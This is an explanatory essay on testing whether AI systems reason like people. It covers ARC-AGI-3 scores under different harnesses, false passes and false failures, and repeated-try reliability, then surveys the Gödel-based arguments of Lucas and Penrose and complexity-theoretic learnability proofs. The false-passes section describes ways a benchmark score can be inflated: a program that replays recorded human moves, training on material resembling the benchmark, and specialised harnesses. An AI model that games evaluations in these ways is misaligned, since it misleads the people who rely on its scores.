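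Each environment in *ARC-AGI-3* is a turn-based game on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can use up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell, and has to discover what these actions do and how to win. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, so that the games would require only basic notions such as objects, symmetry and gravity. The first level is an easy introduction to the game, and later levels combine several rules. Every level after the first had to remain unsolved after a million random moves.

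When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored between 0.10% and 0.40%. By early July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July.

Some of the early failures were due to the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why GPT-5.6 Sol played badly. After every move, the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning and kept only the moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI changed it to keep the reasoning and summarise old material instead of dropping it (compaction). The score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much. OpenAI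 estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on the same games.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares this 38.3% with the 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. The two scores come from different games, because official scores use a "semi-private" set of 55 games that the public can't see. It isn't clear which set is easier, because the technical report describes the public games as easier and ARC Prize's testing policy describes them as harder.

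François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, responded that harnesses built for ARC-AGI-3 should not count, but that general settings available to every customer are fair if testers report both the settings and the cost. The foundation now uses two harnesses. The standard one gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own features for keeping reasoning and summarising long conversations.

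ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September results for both, at six settings for how much the model reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
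| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

With the adapter, Astra scored higher and cost less at its lowest setting than at its highest with the standard harness. The scores in the adapter column differ little and follow no clear order, so the 99.9% from the best of the six runs may be partly due to luck.

OpenAI's headline comparison was 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those scores come from different harnesses, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, and the like-for-like scores are 62.7% and 7.8%. But TNW's title exaggerates, because a harness can't play the games by itself. Even when GPT-5.6 Sol could keep its reasoning, it scored only 38.3% on the public games, so the newer model probably accounts for much of the improvement.

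Which harness is fairer depends on the claim being tested. The human testers could remember their thinking from a move earlier, so a harness that deletes a model's reasoning imposes a handicap that no person had. The adapter comes closer to equal conditions for a comparison with people. ARC Prize argues for keeping the standard harness because it treats all developers alike and because a future AGI should be able to manage with its own notes. This requirement is reasonable, but it differs from matching the people who took the test.

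Newer models have raised both scores. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with the adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8% respectively. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score with the standard harness, at 81.2%. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table of scores up to 20 November, lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% but doesn't specify the harness. Someone who saw only that table could think Fable 5.2 had beaten the original Astra's standard score by 35 points, when the difference under the standard harness was 18.5.

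### Actions, thinking and money

Astra also learned the games in fewer actions than people did. With the adapter at maximum effort, 96% of the time it used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level, and on average it needed about half as many. ARC Prize had expected people to keep an advantage in efficiency, because even an AI that could solve a game might need much more exploration.

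The benchmark counts only moves that affect the game as actions, so a model that thinks for an hour before pressing a key uses one action. It therefore measures how much experience a system needs, but not how much computing it needs to learn from that experience. If the games were timed, Astra might lose some of its advantage.

The adapter run that scored 99.9% cost about $342 per game. Human participants received roughly $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. Both figures are fees, so they are at least the same kind of cost. ARC Prize suggests the energy used by a person's brain as a closer comparison and prices it at well under a cent per game, but a model's price covers much more than electricity, so that comparison overstates the model's relative cost.

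The testing policy also caps each run at $10,000, but all twelve Astra runs cost more, from $17,332 to $49,791. There may be a good reason for the exception, but the cap is only useful to readers if the report discloses when runs exceed it.

Systems can also score well with much less computing power. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an open model that scored 75.56 on the ARC-AGI-3 competition's public leaderboard, with one graphics processor, nine hours and no internet access. But its developers designed and trained it for the competition, so its score is weaker evidence of how it would do on an unrelated task than the same score from a general-purpose model would be.

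### Why the benchmark's makers do not call this AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can learn anything people can, just as efficiently. ARC-AGI-3 covers only a small part of that. Its games have a fixed format, their rules involve no chance, and each level has a definite goal. Real problems are often more complex and open-ended. The foundation had already said at the launch, before Astra succeeded, that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI.

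The technical report set a lower target, which was to match human efficiency on unseen games, and Astra met it with the adapter. According to Faisal, ARC-AGI-4 is due in early 2027 and will test whether systems can create new ideas. ARC-AGI-3 was not a test for AGI, and its target was separate from the larger claim from the beginning, so introducing a new test is not a case of moving the goalposts, which AI researchers are sometimes accused of.

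### False passes

A false pass is a good score from a system that lacks the ability being tested. The simplest cause is that the system has seen the answers. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying moves that people had recorded. The program is a small working version of Block's conversation machine, which takes its replies from stored conversations.

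Majumdar gives a bound on how much leaks can matter. If developers adapt a system using n sample tasks, its expected score on those tasks differs from its expected score on new ones by at most √(2I/n), where I measures how much information the finished system contains about the particular sample. With 100 tasks and an I of 2 (about three bits), the bound is 20 percentage points. If the system contains no information about the sample, the expected difference is zero. This is the reason to use a held-out test, whose items the developers kept out of the training data.

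Keeping the exact test items secret isn't always enough, because a model can train on similar ones. ARC Prize found signs that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had trained on material from the earlier ARC-AGI puzzles, in which numbers stand for colours. The prompt didn't mention the benchmark or the colours, but the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which match the puzzles' colour code. Developers can also generate millions of similar puzzles, have a model solve them, and train it on the correct solutions. The model may then do very well on secret puzzles of that type without being much better at unfamiliar problems.

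Leaked solutions are unlikely to explain the gap between Astra's two scores, because they would have helped with either harness. Practice on similar games is harder to rule out. ARC Prize bars companies from keeping the data from its tests, but outsiders can't tell from this what else the companies used in training.

A harness can include the missing ability too. Researchers at Duke University developed one on three of the games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but left it at 0% on a different game. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program and plan with it, and reported 99% on the public games. They ran Claude Opus 4.8 first, used Claude Fable 5 to replay any game that scored below 80, and kept the better score. This is a legitimate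 way to build a system, but the 99% is a combined score for two models with a specialised harness and a second attempt at low-scoring games.

A test can contain a shortcut even if nothing has leaked. In a badly written multiple-choice test, for instance, the longest answer might usually be correct. Altering the questions can expose a system that relies on such cues. Martha Lewis of the University of Amsterdam and Melanie Mitchell did this in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). One type of question asks, "If *abcd* changes to *abce*, what does *ijkl* change to?" The usual answer is *ijkm*. Lewis and Mitchell then supplied a shuffled alphabet, or one made of symbols, and asked for the same kind of change. On the simpler problems, people continued to do well, while the GPT models' accuracy fell sharply. Unlike people, the models were also sensitive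 to the order of the answer options in questions about stories.

Those models, up to GPT-4, are now long out of date, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. Even then, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu disputed the interpretation. They argued that finding the next letter in a shuffled alphabet also requires accurate counting, which early language models were bad at, and showed that GPT-4 did much better when it could run code. Altering a test to prevent false passes can therefore make a system fail because it lacks some other skill, such as counting. A careful tester would first check that the system can find the next letter in the new alphabet, and then test the analogy.

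### False failures

A system can also fail a test for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models puzzles whose difficulty the researchers could raise in small steps. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Beyond a certain number of disks, the models' accuracy fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also reasoned less, even though they had not reached their limit on output length. The researchers took this as evidence of a fundamental barrier.

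Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which listed Claude Opus as a co-author. Lawsen wrote it partly as a joke and later acknowledged errors in it, but two of its objections were serious.

The first was that the models had run out of room to answer. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, and the models had to write out every move. Fifteen disks need 32,767 moves, which at about ten tokens (words or pieces of words) per move would take over 300,000 tokens. The models could write only 64,000. Ten disks need 1,023 moves, or around 10,000 tokens, which would have fitted. The limit can explain why models failed on the largest puzzles, but not why they had already begun to fail at eight to ten disks.

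The second objection was that some puzzles had no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, several pairs of people have to cross in a small boat, under rules about who may be left with whom. Six or more pairs cannot all cross if the boat holds three. The Apple team had included such cases and counted every answer as wrong.

Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). When they used only river crossings that had solutions, the models solved some with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models still struggled at around eight disks, even when the researchers let them work in stages. So the models did not collapse on large river crossings as had been claimed, but at least some of the difficulty with the Tower of Hanoi was real for the models of that time.

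Lawsen also reported that models could write a short program to solve the fifteen-disk puzzle. This shows that they knew the method, which is a different ability from carrying out thousands of steps without a slip. Few people could carry out that many steps in their heads either. The Apple study had no human participants, so it could show that the models had a limit but not that their limit was lower than ours.

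ARC-AGI-3 has a rule that might also produce false failures. To save money, testers stop a system once it has used five times the human baseline of actions on a level. A player has to finish each level to reach the next, so a system stopped for exploring slowly on the first level gets no points for later levels, even if it would have played them perfectly. ARC Prize says the rule makes almost no difference, because a system that slow would get at most 4% for the level anyway. But that figure leaves out the later levels, which count for more.

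### Right once and right every time

Even a valid test can mislead if each system gets only one try at each question. To examine this, researchers at Google tested 18 models on *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026), a set of 544 questions that people find easy. They developed the questions from ones that at least one model had got wrong.

On a single try, the top five models got 96% to 98% of the questions right. The researchers then gave credit only if a model was right on repeated tries and on slightly changed versions of the question. By this standard, the same five averaged 86%. So on roughly one question in ten, the models could give the right answer but did not do so reliably.

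The two scores measure different things. Suppose one model always fails the same 3% of questions, and another has a 3% chance of failing any question on each try. Both score 97% on a single try. If a model has to answer each question correctly five times in a row, the first still scores 97% and the second scores about 86%. The first model's failures are easier for users to plan around, because they can find out which questions it can't answer. The researchers argue that ordinary benchmarks show the best a model can do and hide how badly it can do.

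Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason reduced these errors much less than it reduced errors on text. A claim about reasoning should therefore separate perception errors from reasoning errors. A model that misreads a clock in a picture and then calculates correctly from the wrong time has made an error of perception rather than deduction, though a claim about a household robot would still have to count it.

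The researchers also started from known failures, so the questions are not a random sample of easy ones. The 86% is an estimate for this deliberately awkward set, and models would probably be more consistent on everyday questions. A comparison of models with people should apply the same rule to both, since people also give careless answers when asked nearly the same thing several times.

### What a test report must state

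The checklist uses Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 as an example.

| What to state | Astra's 99.9% |
|---|---|
| The exact model and settings | GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning effort |
| The harness and any tools | Provider Adapter; ARC Prize adds no tools unless it says so |
| The tasks and how the testers chose them | 55 semi-private games, each completed by at least two people |
| Whether the system could have seen these tasks or similar ones | Companies agree not to keep the test data; their training data are not public |
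| The scoring rule, including for missing answers | Efficiency in actions, squared, with more weight on later levels; missing answers count as wrong |
| The budget and the actual cost | Up to five times the human baseline of actions per level; $18,817, above the stated cap of $10,000 |
| The number of runs and which one the score comes from | One run at each of six effort settings; this was the best |
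| The human comparison and its conditions | The median player among those who completed each level, on a first attempt and without notes or code |
| Results on repeated tries and altered versions | None given |
| Evidence that every task has a solution | At least two people completed each game |

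## Checking whether logic or computability rules it out

A failed test shows only that one system fell short under one set of conditions. Showing that no artificial system could ever reproduce human reasoning would require an argument from principle. Rapaport thinks such an argument would have to be logical or mathematical, and knows of none that succeeds. The best-known attempts start from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The case that an artificial system could reproduce human reasoning starts from Turing's work a few years later.

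### The case that some program would do it

In 1936 Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, by following a finite table of rules. Given enough time and tape, a Turing machine can run any ordinary computer program. The Church–Turing thesis, which Alonzo Church proposed independently in a different form, is that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method, such as long multiplication. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* defines a method as effective if it has a finite number of exact instructions, gives its result in a finite number of steps, can be done with only paper and pencil, and requires no ingenuity.

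The Church-Turing thesis concerns only what a person can compute by rote, so it doesn't show that a computer could simulate anything, including a brain, though people often cite it as if it did. Logic alone doesn't prevent a machine from doing more than a person can by rote. A machine that took half as long over each step as over the step before would finish infinitely many steps in a finite time. It could therefore find out whether any given program ever stops, which no Turing machine can do for every program. Nobody knows how to build such a machine, but the obstacle is physical. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a separate principle, that a universal computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system.

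The argument that a program could reproduce human reasoning needs a physical premise of this kind, though a weaker one will do:

1. A person's reasoning depends on physical processes, mainly in the brain.
2. A program could simulate those processes closely enough to respond to the same situations as the person would.
3. So some program would reproduce the person's behaviour.

"Closely enough" means that the program responds in ways the person might have, since the same person may answer a question differently on two mornings. The program doesn't have to reproduce the person molecule by molecule, and it can use random numbers where chance plays a part. The second premise fits what biologists know about the brain, but nobody has proved it.

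The conclusion is only that a suitable program exists. That program might take a thousand years to produce each answer. The argument gives no method for finding the program and leaves open whether it would understand anything. Searle (2002) denies that it would, but still accepts that a computer could simulate the brain's operations. *Computation and the Brain* likewise treats the brain as equivalent to a Turing machine in a very abstract sense, but this equivalence tells us little by itself about how the brain works.

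If a test has a fixed, finite list of questions, a program could pass it by storing all the right answers. Like Block's conversation machine, this program would be poor evidence of reasoning, but its existence means that no proof of uncomputability can show that such a test is impossible to pass. These proofs matter only for claims about an unlimited range of problems.

### What Gödel proved

A formal system is a set of axioms and inference rules defined so exactly that a computer could check whether any supposed proof follows them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* states the first incompleteness theorem, that any consistent formal system in which one can do a certain amount of elementary arithmetic is incomplete, meaning there are statements in its language that it can neither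 prove nor disprove.

For any such system F, Gödel showed how to construct a statement G that F can't prove if it is consistent. G is about whole numbers, but Gödel used numbers as a code for statements and proofs, and in this code G amounts to "F does not prove G". Suppose that F did prove G. F can do enough arithmetic to check proofs, so it could also prove that a proof of G exists. But G amounts to the claim that no such proof exists, so F would have contradicted itself. Therefore, if F is consistent, it doesn't prove G, and G is true. (Showing that F can't disprove G either takes a slightly stronger assumption, which J. Barkley Rosser avoided in 1936 by using a different statement.)

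A different system can still prove G, if only by taking it as an axiom. Gödel's second theorem is that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, although another system may be able to.

### The arguments of Lucas and Penrose

The philosopher Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used the first theorem to argue that minds are not machines:

1. Suppose that some machine is a complete model of a person's mind.
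2. The statements of arithmetic that the machine can produce as true are the theorems of a formal system F.
3. F is consistent.
4. By Gödel's theorem, the machine can't produce F's statement G as true.
5. The person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
6. So the person can do something that the machine can't, and the machine is not a complete model.

Adding G to the machine's axioms doesn't help, because the resulting machine has a new statement that it can't prove. Giving the machine a procedure for adding such statements forever doesn't help either, because the machine with that procedure also corresponds to a formal system.

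Most critics reject step 5. Gödel's reasoning shows that G is true *if* F is consistent, and F can usually prove this conditional statement too. The person must know that F is consistent to assert G outright. The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this objection in 1960, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a wide consensus that such arguments fail. We can be confident that a textbook system of arithmetic is consistent because its few axioms seem obviously true. But F is supposed to describe all of a person's mathematical reasoning, and its rules might fill millions of pages.

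Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, gives an example of how hard it can be to know that a system is consistent. Adding the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, to the standard axioms of arithmetic produces a system that is consistent only if the hypothesis is true. In 2018, therefore, nobody knew whether the system was consistent. The objection is general, because anyone who could always tell whether a system was consistent could settle every conjecture of the same logical form. No program can do that, so Lucas can't assume that people can without assuming what he wants to prove.

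The physicist Roger Penrose defended a similar argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) he added one that doesn't require anyone to inspect F, and Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, finds it much more interesting than the first. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* follows Chalmers's summary, which goes roughly like this:

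1. Suppose that F captures all my powers of reasoning.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths. So F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the supposition that I am F.
3. A sound system is consistent, so I can conclude that F′'s own Gödel statement, G′, is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ can't prove G′.
5. But I reached G′ using only my reasoning and the supposition, and F′ contains both. So F′ can prove G′.
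6. Steps 4 and 5 contradict each other, so no formal system captures my reasoning.

This version still requires knowledge of consistency, which comes from step 2, where I claim to know that my own reasoning is sound. Chalmers argues that this claim alone leads to a contradiction. If he is right, the contradiction in step 6 gives us no reason to reject the supposition about F.

Mathematicians' mistakes also cast doubt on step 2. The computer scientist Drew McDermott pointed out that Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879 and that nobody exposed its flaw until 1890. Penrose answered that mathematicians can correct such mistakes by their own standards, and that only the statements they regard as "unassailably" true should count. This excuses Kempe's error, but the argument then requires mathematicians to know, just as unassailably, that everything they regard this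 way is true, and they have no obvious way of knowing that.

### Being a machine without knowing which

Turing considered the objection from Gödel's theorem in 1950, before Lucas published it. He replied that people make mistakes too, and that defeating one machine is a "petty triumph" because another machine could answer the question. Lucas responded that he was asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which are better, so a single difference would be enough to show that they are not the same.

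The difference may only be between insiders and outsiders. In 1962 C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Lucas contradicts himself if he asserts it, but anyone else can assert it consistently. This doesn't show that Lucas's mind works on different principles from everyone else's.

Putnam also suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines, which Gödel's theorem doesn't cover. Lucas objected that an inconsistent system can prove anything, whereas people who notice that they have contradicted themselves withdraw one of the two statements. He held that Gödel's theorem would still apply to a fallible machine that corrected itself in the same way. This is doubtful, because the theorem applies to a set of statements only if some program can list all of them and nothing else. If a machine sometimes withdraws statements, there may be no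 program that lists exactly the ones it will never withdraw.

In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf argued that a person might be a Turing machine without being able to find out which one. The program might be so complicated that nobody could construct its Gödel statement. Lucas answered that other mathematicians and computers could help construct it. Even if they did, someone would still have to establish that the system is consistent.

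Later results support Benacerraf. Koellner describes a set of assumptions about an ideal mathematician who knows every truth of elementary logic and all the consequences of what they know, and who is never wrong. No real person meets these assumptions. William Reinhardt proved that they are compatible with the mathematician being equivalent to a Turing machine, and Timothy Carlson proved that the mathematician could even know that they are equivalent to one. But the mathematician can't know which machine it is, just as you can know that some ticket in a raffle will win without knowing which one. So nobody can derive Lucas's conclusion from these assumptions alone.

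Gödel drew a more careful conclusion in a 1951 lecture. Either the human mind, even in pure mathematics, infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or there are problems about whole-number equations that no human proof could ever settle, or both. This follows because if a formal system F captured exactly what people could ever prove, and people proved only truths, then F's statement G would be true and we could never prove it. If the second alternative holds, a machine could match us in mathematics, and there would be truths that neither could prove.

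Gödel believed the first alternative but knew that his theorems didn't establish it. Koellner shows that the either-or conclusion follows from his explicit assumptions, although he doubts whether the idea of an ideal human mind makes enough sense to support the debate. Avron (2020) lists several other writers who criticise Gödel's conclusion.

### What Lucas and Penrose would rule out

If either argument worked, it would defeat the narrow claim that a machine can prove every mathematical statement that a person with unlimited time and paper could prove. It would not affect a claim about how often real mathematicians solve a given set of problems. D. Boyer objected in 1983 that a person produces only a finite amount in a lifetime, so a program could reproduce all of it. Lucas replied that the question is what a person could do, which confirms how hard his claim would be to test.

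Lucas also didn't rule out an artificial mind. He allowed that a complicated enough construction of valves and relays might begin to have a mind of its own, and even answer Gödel's question correctly. He would no longer call it a machine, because nobody could explain its behaviour by the workings of its parts. His conclusion therefore applies to minds that follow a fixed program, not to everything engineers might build.

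Penrose rejects the second premise of the simulation argument. He thinks that physics contains processes no computer can simulate, and that consciousness arises from quantum processes in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells. The vision scientist Stanley Klein objected that the brain is probably too warm for quantum effects to influence nerve cells this way. Chalmers found little reason to accept Penrose's physics without the argument from Gödel. Even if Penrose is right, an artificial device that used the same physical processes might reproduce human reasoning, though a program could not.

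Machine proofs of famous theorems don't refute Lucas or Penrose, who claim that no machine could prove everything that people could. A machine might prove the Riemann hypothesis and a thousand other theorems and still be unable to prove one statement that a person could. Their arguments never implied that machines couldn't prove ordinary theorems. The standard axioms of set theory are enough for all ordinary mathematics, and a simple program could find every theorem that follows from them by checking all possible proofs in order of length. The program would be far too slow to be practical, but Lucas and Penrose are arguing about what a machine could prove with unlimited time.

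Such proofs are good evidence against a different claim, that machines can't find difficult proofs in a reasonable time. Likewise, if every AI system failed to prove some famous conjecture, that would not support Lucas's argument.

### Accurate, trusted and human-level

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove a more limited result. Lucas needed people to know that a system was consistent. Panigrahy and Sharan make a similar requirement an explicit condition, and show that no AI system can have all three of these properties:

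- **Accurate:** it never gives a wrong answer, although it may say "don't know".
- **Trusted:** some group of people assume that it is accurate.
- **Human-level:** whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

Their main example is checking whether a computer program always stops. They call such a program "well-behaved". Suppose that A is an AI system that takes in any program and answers "well-behaved", "not well-behaved" or "don't know". In the simplest case, A always finishes and always gives the same answer to the same question. We then write a new program, which Panigrahy and Sharan call Gödel_program. A program can contain a description of itself, so this one can do the following:

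1. Ask A whether Gödel_program is well-behaved.
2. If A answers "well-behaved", run forever.
3. If A gives any other answer, stop.

If A answered "well-behaved", the program would run forever, and if A answered "not well-behaved", the program would stop, so A would be wrong either way. An accurate A therefore has to answer "don't know", and then the program stops. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can work out that the program is well-behaved, and so solve a problem that A can't.

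In this simple case, trust isn't necessary, because anyone with enough time could run the program and watch it stop. The full proof also covers systems that use chance or may never finish. It uses a program with infinitely many possible inputs, so nobody could check them all by running it. To prove that the program always stops, people must assume that A is accurate.

The three conditions do different work, as we can see by dropping one at a time:

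| Condition dropped | What happens |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | A system that chooses between "well-behaved" and "not well-behaved" by tossing a coin counts as human-level, because it always has some chance of being right |
| Trust | The full proof no longer works, since people can't use A's accuracy as a premise. A system that may search without limit could perhaps match everything people can prove, like the unidentifiable machine that Benacerraf described |
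| Human-level | A system can answer only when it has found a proof and otherwise say "don't know". It could be accurate, trusted and very useful |

The definition of "human-level" is weak in one respect, because the coin-tossing system meets it even though nobody would want to rely on that system. The definition is also extremely strict, because failing on a single problem disqualifies a system.

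The conflict remains even if the system is allowed some uncertainty. Panigrahy and Sharan consider systems that only have to be calibrated. If such a system answers "halts" with probability *p*, the true probability that the program halts must be within 0.25 of *p*. For any calibrated system that always finishes, they construct a program that provably halts at least 99% of the time, but the system always answers "don't know" about it.

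The main result also extends to planning, to searching networks, and to other properties of a program's behaviour, such as whether it ever does something harmful. In a version with a time limit, a program asks A whether it will still be running after a million steps, and stops only if A answers yes. If the program stopped within the limit, A's answer would have been wrong, so anyone who trusts A to be accurate knows that the program will still be running. A itself needs nearly a million steps before it can safely answer yes.

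This is consistent with the earlier point about finite tests, because each of these problems is built around a particular system. A tester who sets the questions before the system is built is very unlikely to include a program that the system fails on. If developers later train an improved system to handle that program, the new system will fail on a different one.

This theorem therefore refutes the claim that a system people assume to be infallible can solve every problem for which people have a proof. It does not refute the claim that a system can check ordinary software as well as professional programmers do, since that claim allows some failures and real software seldom refers to the system checking it. Panigrahy and Sharan agree that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

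They also say they are not trying to show that human reasoning is superior. A second AI system that assumed A was accurate could solve A's problem as easily as a person could. The same trap works on people. Suppose a program asks an expert, Anna, whether it will stop, then runs forever if she says yes and stops otherwise. If Anna is never wrong, she can't say yes, so the program stops. Colleagues who trust her can easily say that it stops, but Anna can't tell the program that.

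## Checking whether human reasoning is too complex to learn or model

Even if some program could reason like a person, it might be impossible to find. The simulation argument gives no method for finding it, and some critics think any search would take far too long. Others think that mathematics can't describe a mind well enough for anyone to build one, or that human thinking isn't computation.

### A theorem about learning from people

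In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues accept for the sake of argument that human thinking is a form of computation, but argue that creating a human-like or human-level system by machine learning is still intractable.

A problem is tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, which means the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If solving a problem of size n takes n³ steps, size 100 takes a million steps. If it takes 2ⁿ steps, size 100 takes about 10³⁰ steps, and a computer that performs a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years.

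The argument imagines an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under better conditions than any real engineer. Dr Ingenia can draw samples of human behaviour in all sorts of situations, free of errors and bias, and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The task, which van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, such that

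Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation described by a string of n bits, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours a person might show in s. The limit K is the memory available for storing the program. The left-hand side is the probability that the program does something a person might do in s, and |B_s|/|B| is the probability that a behaviour chosen at random from B is something a person might do in s.

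In Wason's puzzle, for example, there are 16 ways to choose from four cards, including choosing none. If people only ever made four of these choices, a random program would make a human choice 25% of the time. Dr Ingenia's program only has to beat that by a small margin, ε(n). The margin can shrink as situations become more complex, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1 over some fixed power of n. A margin of 1/n², for instance, would be one in ten thousand for situations of 100 bits. The learning method's probability of success can be just as small.

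The proof relies on a known hard problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies samples of n-bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1, along with a size limit k, and promises that one of two things is true:

- Some efficient program no longer than k predicts every label correctly.
- No program that short, however slow, predicts the labels noticeably better than tossing a coin.

Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that deciding which case holds is NP-hard, even though the two cases are very different. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time method can solve NP-hard problems, but nobody has proved it.

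Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

1. Suppose that some method M solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance problem. Treat its strings as situations and its labels as behaviours, and set K equal to k.
3. Run M many times, test each resulting program on new samples, and keep the best one.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, the first case must be true, because no such program exists in the second. If it doesn't, the second case is almost certainly true, because otherwise M would have found a better program.
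5. M therefore provides a quick solution to Perfect-vs-Chance. Since that problem is intractable, M can't exist.

They conclude that any system built in the next few decades is extremely unlikely to be anything like a human mind. They call existing systems "decoys" that seem human-like only because people don't test them rigorously. They apply the same conclusion to single abilities such as reasoning or language, because each can deal with an unlimited range of situations. They argue that building a mind piece by piece wouldn't help, because a quick way to build and combine the pieces would be a quick way to build the whole.

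### Whether the proof is about people

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the flaw in step 2. The proof introduces the samples as human behaviour, but step 2 requires method M to learn the labels of a Perfect-vs-Chance problem, which may have nothing to do with people. A method could be good at learning human behaviour and fail completely on those labels. It then wouldn't solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and there would be no contradiction.

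The proof does work if M must learn from any samples a program could quickly generate. But then it shows only that some patterns are easy for a program to produce but too hard to learn from examples. Computer scientists have known this since Leslie Valiant's work in the 1980s.

To show that the proof must be flawed, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that learning to label these photographs is intractable. Yet Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues trained a neural network to do this in 2012. In case their success is attributed to luck, Guerzhoy adds the much simpler task of learning to sort images by whether their average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale. The same argument would also apply to this task, which is clearly tractable.

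The underlying mistake is inferring that a particular case is hard because the general problem is. In a satisfiability problem, for instance, the task is to determine whether a list of conditions on true-or-false statements can all hold at once. These problems are NP-hard in general, but they can be solved quickly when each condition involves at most two statements. A proof that human behaviour is too hard to learn would need to use facts that distinguish human behaviour from arbitrary data, and the proof by van Rooij and colleagues uses none.

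Human behaviour also has a lot of structure. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and the scenes they respond to contain objects made of recognisable parts. A learning method can use structure through its inductive biases, which are built-in tendencies to prefer some patterns to others. The network that succeeded on ImageNet, for example, applied the same small feature detectors across the whole image, which helps with photographs but would be useless for random dots.

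Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable, and nobody has proved that suitable biases exist for all of it. But children provide some evidence that such biases exist, because a child learns to behave like other people from a limited number of examples. If human thinking is computation, as the argument assumes, then a child's brain is a learning method of the kind the theorem is supposed to rule out.

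The size limit causes another problem. In the second case of Perfect-vs-Chance, no program of length k or less beats chance, but a longer one might. The proof therefore depends on the difficulty of finding a program that fits within the limit, and an engineer with room for a much longer program than necessary may have an easier task. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that an engineer who buys more memory faces the same problem with a larger K. But if the human behaviour to be learned stays the same, a larger K can't make the task harder and may make it much easier.

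### Where the dispute stands

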